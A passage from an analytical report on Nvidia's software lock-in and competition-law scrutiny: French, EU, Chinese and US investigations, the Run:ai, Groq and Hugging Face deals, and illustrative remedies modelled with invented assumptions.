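The strongest sign that Nvidia had gained power in software would be customers paying for its software to use on other companies' chips, because they would have to value the software itself and couldn't be paying for it as part of the price of an Nvidia GPU. AI Enterprise provides no such evidence, because Nvidia licenses it for its own GPUs. Slurm support does, on a very small scale. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier supercomputer uses AMD GPUs and runs Slurm, and any owner of a similar machine who buys support from SchedMD now pays Nvidia.

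If Hugging Face doubled its hosting fees and kept its customers while other hosts charged less for the same models and comparable service, it would have pricing power as well as a large audience.

Favouritism would be harder to prove, because AMD's software often lags for reasons unrelated to Nvidia. A researcher could record how long each new model takes to run well on Nvidia's and AMD's chips, both in Transformers and in software that Nvidia doesn't own. Nvidia's ownership would be a likely cause if AMD's delay grew only in Transformers after the purchase, but AMD's own engineering would be the more likely explanation if the delay grew everywhere.

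## What competition authorities have alleged and decided

Competition authorities can demand contracts, delivery records and internal messages that outsiders never see. Authorities in France, the European Union, the United States and China have all examined Nvidia, but none has announced a final decision that the company illegally shut out competitors.

| Authority | Subject | Furthest stage reached | Latest status |
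|---|---|---|---|
| France | Nvidia's conduct in the GPU market | Investigation | Close to finishing in July 2026 |
| European Commission | Purchase of Run:ai | Decision | Approved without conditions in December 2024 |
| China | Promises Nvidia made when it bought Mellanox | Preliminary finding of a violation | Penalties still possible in early 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Purchase of the chip designer Arm | Formal charge | Nvidia gave up the deal in February 2022, before any ruling |
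| US Justice Department | Sales practices, investments and acquisitions | Investigation | Continuing in November 2026 |
| US Justice Department | Purchase of Hugging Face | Merger review | Awaiting clearance in December 2026 |

A high margin isn't illegal in itself. The US Supreme Court held in 2004 that a company may charge monopoly prices if it has done nothing improper to gain or keep its monopoly. European law can forbid excessive prices, but authorities rarely bring such cases. Giving away popular software is also weak evidence of a violation, because it normally benefits customers. An authority would have a stronger case if it found a contract that penalises customers for buying from rivals, a change that breaks compatibility for no technical reason, or evidence that Nvidia delivers more chips to loyal customers.

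### France and the dependence on CUDA

French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023, during a wider inquiry into cloud computing. In June 2024 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published an opinion on generative AI. The authority warned that the industry depended on CUDA, which it described as the only software fully compatible with the GPUs that AI developers needed. It was also concerned about Nvidia's investments in specialised clouds such as CoreWeave, and listed ways chip suppliers might abuse their position, including unfair contract terms and discrimination between customers.

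The opinion was a study of the market and did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. Developers may depend on CUDA simply because it is good, so to prove abuse, the authority would have to identify something Nvidia did to maintain that dependence.

Reuters reported in July 2024 that France's competition authority was preparing to charge Nvidia. Two years later its chief investigator, Umberto Berkani, said "we are nearing the end of the investigation" but gave no date for a ruling, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*. The investigators can then bring formal charges in a statement of objections. Nvidia could reply in writing and at a hearing before a separate panel decided the case. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue, or about $22 billion on Nvidia's fiscal 2026 sales, though fines are usually far lower.

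### The European Commission and Run:ai

The Israeli company Run:ai makes software that divides GPUs among an organization's users and programs. Nvidia agreed to buy the company in April 2024 for a reported $700 million. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, examined whether Nvidia might make its GPUs work less well with software that competes with Run:ai's.

The Commission found that Nvidia probably dominated the world market for data-centre GPUs. It still approved the purchase of Run:ai, because Run:ai had no significant position in its own market and customers could use other compatible software or write their own. Nvidia's dominance in chips was not enough to block the deal unless Nvidia also had the ability and a reason to harm other schedulers.

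Run:ai's software supported only Nvidia's GPUs at the time. When the purchase closed, Run:ai promised to make the software open source so that others could extend it to more chips, and Nvidia released its core as KAI Scheduler in April 2025. AMD can therefore adapt the code for its own GPUs, but it has to do the work itself.

The Commission's right to review the Run:ai deal was more controversial than the decision it reached. Run:ai's sales were too small for an automatic EU review, so Italy, which can examine some small mergers under its own law, asked the Commission to take the case. A few weeks earlier, the EU's highest court had ruled that the Commission couldn't accept such requests from countries without the power to review a merger themselves. Nvidia sued the Commission in early 2025, arguing that it should not have accepted Italy's request either.

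That argument matters for Hugging Face, which has annual revenue of only about $150 million. The lower of the two EU thresholds requires at least two of the companies involved to have EU sales above €100 million each. Hugging Face would need to earn roughly three-quarters of its revenue in the EU to reach that figure. Otherwise, the Commission would probably need a request from a country such as Italy.

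### China and the Mellanox promises

In 2020, China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox on several conditions. Nvidia had to keep supplying its GPUs and Mellanox's network equipment to Chinese customers on fair terms, and could not force customers to buy them together. It also had to keep both compatible with other companies' products.

China's market regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. The following September, during trade talks with the United States, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the conditions and China's competition law. It published few details. Nvidia replied that it obeyed the law "in all respects".

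The dispute seems to be mainly about US export controls. According to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's February 2026 annual report, the regulators object that Nvidia broke the terms of the Mellanox approval by selling weaker products in China to comply with those controls. Nvidia still faced possible fines and restrictions on its business there.

On that account, the case is poor evidence about lock-in, because Nvidia couldn't supply its best chips without breaking US law. The finding would be stronger evidence if the regulator published proof that Nvidia had forced customers to buy its networking equipment or made its GPUs work badly with other companies' networks.

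### The US inquiry into Nvidia's sales

The US Justice Department's investigation began under President Joe Biden and has continued under President Donald Trump. It covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it put pressure on buyers, according to Stan. Nvidia said in 2024 that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them best.

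According to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, which relays a Reuters report, officials are asking whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of scarce chips to customers that also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, an AI chip start-up. This is the most serious reported suspicion, but 鲍 cautions that an investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

Such an offer could be very effective in a shortage. Suppose a customer orders 10,000 GPUs at $30,000 each and $57 million of networking, and another supplier offers an equally good network for 30% less. The customer would save $17 million by switching. But if switching meant receiving 1,000 fewer GPUs, and each GPU would have brought in $72,000 and cost $10,000 to run, the customer would lose $32 million in profit, so it would buy Nvidia's network even though it was no better.

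To prove this, officials would need to compare similar customers. A customer that buys Nvidia's whole system may have its data centre ready sooner, so it could get its chips first without any improper deal. A difference in deliveries between equally prepared customers would be more suspicious, especially if Nvidia's salespeople had linked deliveries to networking orders in writing.

In an earlier EU case against Intel, payments to hold back its rival AMD were much easier to condemn than loyalty discounts. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, partly for giving computer makers discounts on condition that they bought nearly all their processors from Intel. EU courts later annulled the fine because the Commission had not adequately shown that the discounts could exclude an equally efficient rival, but they upheld the finding that Intel had illegally paid computer makers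 to delay or restrict products with AMD's chips.

Nvidia's financing of its customers raises a similar issue. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's help for smaller clouds buying its chips could expose it to an antitrust lawsuit. A loan guarantee alone leaves the customer free to buy other chips, but the agreement for OpenAI's Ohio campus also makes Nvidia the only supplier of AI computing there. US courts have often looked for exclusive contracts that close at least 30% to 40% of a market to rivals. If the Ohio site buys $175 billion of equipment every five years, that averages $35 billion a year, less than 8% of Nvidia's current annual revenue and an even smaller share of the whole market. This contract alone probably wouldn't reach the 30% to 40% range, though many like it together could.

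### The Groq licence

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's chip technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the deal at $17 billion, while Stan puts it at $20 billion. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information about whether it chose this arrangement to avoid a merger review.

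The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can license the same technology to others. Companies normally have to notify US authorities of large acquisitions, and an exclusive patent licence can count as one, but a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't. To judge the deal's effect on competition, authorities would mainly need to know whether Groq can still compete without the people who left. If it can't, the deal may have removed a rival as completely as a purchase would have. Nvidia calls the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed" and says it rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers.

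In late November, Attorney General Todd Blanche said he had no reason to consider Nvidia anything but a good corporate citizen. But he was answering questions about national security, and the antitrust reviews of Nvidia's deals were continuing, according to *US Justice Department did not open probe into Jensen Huang before reinstatement* (Rosenzweig-Ziff, Banco and colleagues, 2026).

### The review of the Hugging Face purchase

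The Justice Department's questions about Hugging Face cover control of a distribution point, whether Nvidia could use the site to gain leverage over rivals, and what would happen to Hugging Face's own competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

*輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that, by 29 October, the US Justice Department had not publicly challenged Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face or issued a second request, the demand for documents that starts an in-depth US merger review. Second requests are confidential unless someone discloses them. In early December, the companies were still waiting for clearance and expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026).

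Officials reviewing a merger need evidence that Nvidia would be able to harm competition and would gain from doing so. They don't have to show that it has already misused the site, because the review is about future effects.

| Possible harm | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse support for rival chips | Plans to delay or refuse rivals' code, or past delays in software Nvidia bought | Rivals can easily add support themselves |
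| Better placement for Nvidia's products | Tests showing that default settings and rankings strongly affect which chips people rent | Users routinely change the defaults, or rank hosts by price |
| Use of rivals' private data | Records showing that the site holds rivals' unreleased models or plans, and that Nvidia's engineers could see them | The useful data is already public, or Nvidia's engineers have no access |

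The reported questions about leverage and distribution fit the first two concerns. The reports have not mentioned rivals' data, but it was central to the last US attempt to stop an Nvidia acquisition. Arm licenses processor designs to many chip companies, which share their plans with it. When the Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, it argued that Nvidia would gain access to those plans and that Arm would lose its customers' trust. Hugging Face publishes much of what it holds, so a similar concern would have to rest on private models, customers' hosting records and early access to new releases.

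The risk of losing Hugging Face's revenue would not by itself deter Nvidia from favouring its own chips on the platform. If favouritism brought in about $200 million of extra sales, or 0.04% of Nvidia's annual revenue, Nvidia would earn $150 million of gross profit at its October margin, enough to make up for losing all of Hugging Face's present revenue. Nvidia would still risk losing developers' trust.

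Whether Nvidia could hurt rivals this way therefore matters more. The Commission approved the Run:ai deal partly because Run:ai was a small supplier and there were good alternatives to it. That argument would be weaker for Hugging Face, the leading site for open models. But developers can copy most of the files, and AMD can fix most of the code, which limits how long Nvidia could hold a rival back.

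A formal merger condition would be stronger than Nvidia's promise to keep the site open, because the authority could punish Nvidia for breaking it.

### What each remedy would change

If an authority finds a violation, it can fine Nvidia and order it to change its conduct. The table applies the price formula to the small and large buyers in the earlier example to give a rough idea of who would benefit from each remedy. The effects assumed for each remedy are invented.

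| Remedy | Assumed effect | Highest price, 1,000 chips | Highest price, 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $46,000 | $26,100 |
| Nvidia publishes more technical information | *S* falls from $20 million to $10 million | $36,000 | $26,050 |
| Nvidia drops the licence ban on translation | A translator costs $2 million to adopt but runs programs at 80% speed | $37,000 | $26,100 |
| Nvidia makes its libraries work on rival chips | θ falls from 1.2 to 1.1, and *S* to $2 million | $25,000 | $23,010 |

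The European Commission's 2004 order against Microsoft is a precedent for requiring a company to publish technical information. Microsoft had to give makers of competing servers the information their products needed to work properly with Windows. The Commission later fined Microsoft again for charging too much for that information, so this kind of order needs years of supervision. A similar order against Nvidia could cover the interfaces between CUDA's components and the connections between its GPUs and other companies' equipment. Rivals would still have to write fast kernels for their own chips, so *S* would probably fall more than θ.

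Removing the ban on translating compiled CUDA programs would mainly help customers without the source code. In the table, translated programs run more slowly, which raises θ from 1.2 to 1.5, but the small buyer still gains because it avoids most of the switching cost. The large buyer would rather spend $20 million on rewriting its programs than lose a fifth of their speed on 200,000 chips. This remedy would also barely affect Nvidia's incentive to improve its software, since people would use a slow translation only if they had no better way to leave.

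Forcing Nvidia to adapt its libraries to rivals' chips would lower prices for both buyers, but it would damage investment the most. Nvidia would have to pay engineers to improve AMD's products, and AMD would have less reason to write good libraries of its own. Nvidia could also comply by releasing slow, badly maintained versions, so an authority would have to judge the quality of thousands of kernels.

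Unbundling CUDA by charging for it separately would leave the total price much the same. A ban on linking GPU deliveries to networking orders would be more useful, because losing a GPU allocation acts like an additional switching cost, worth $32 million in the example with 10,000 GPUs. The ban would barely weaken Nvidia's incentive to design better networks, since it could still sell them on speed and reliability. An order to sell every part of an NVL72 rack separately would be riskier, because the rack's speed depends on Nvidia designing its GPUs and NVLink switches together.

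Conditions on the Hugging Face purchase would mostly prevent θ from rising. If weaker support for rival chips raised θ from 1.2 to 1.25, the highest price would rise by $1,500 per chip for either buyer. An authority could require Nvidia to accept rivals' code on the same terms as its own and to keep rivals' private data away from its chip engineers. Nvidia has already promised something close to the first condition, so it would be giving up little. But conditions that last for years can conflict with later laws and give a government leverage in a trade dispute, as China's Mellanox case shows.

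Nvidia could lose much of its software income and still have good reason to develop CUDA. If software accounts for even 10% of Nvidia's prices, it brings in about $12 billion a quarter. Half of the company's research budget in the April quarter was about $3 billion, so a remedy that halved software income would still leave about twice that amount. But this income comes from software that has already succeeded, and a company that expected to share its successes with rivals might take fewer risks on unproven software.

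None of these remedies would lower prices much while rivals have no chips to sell.
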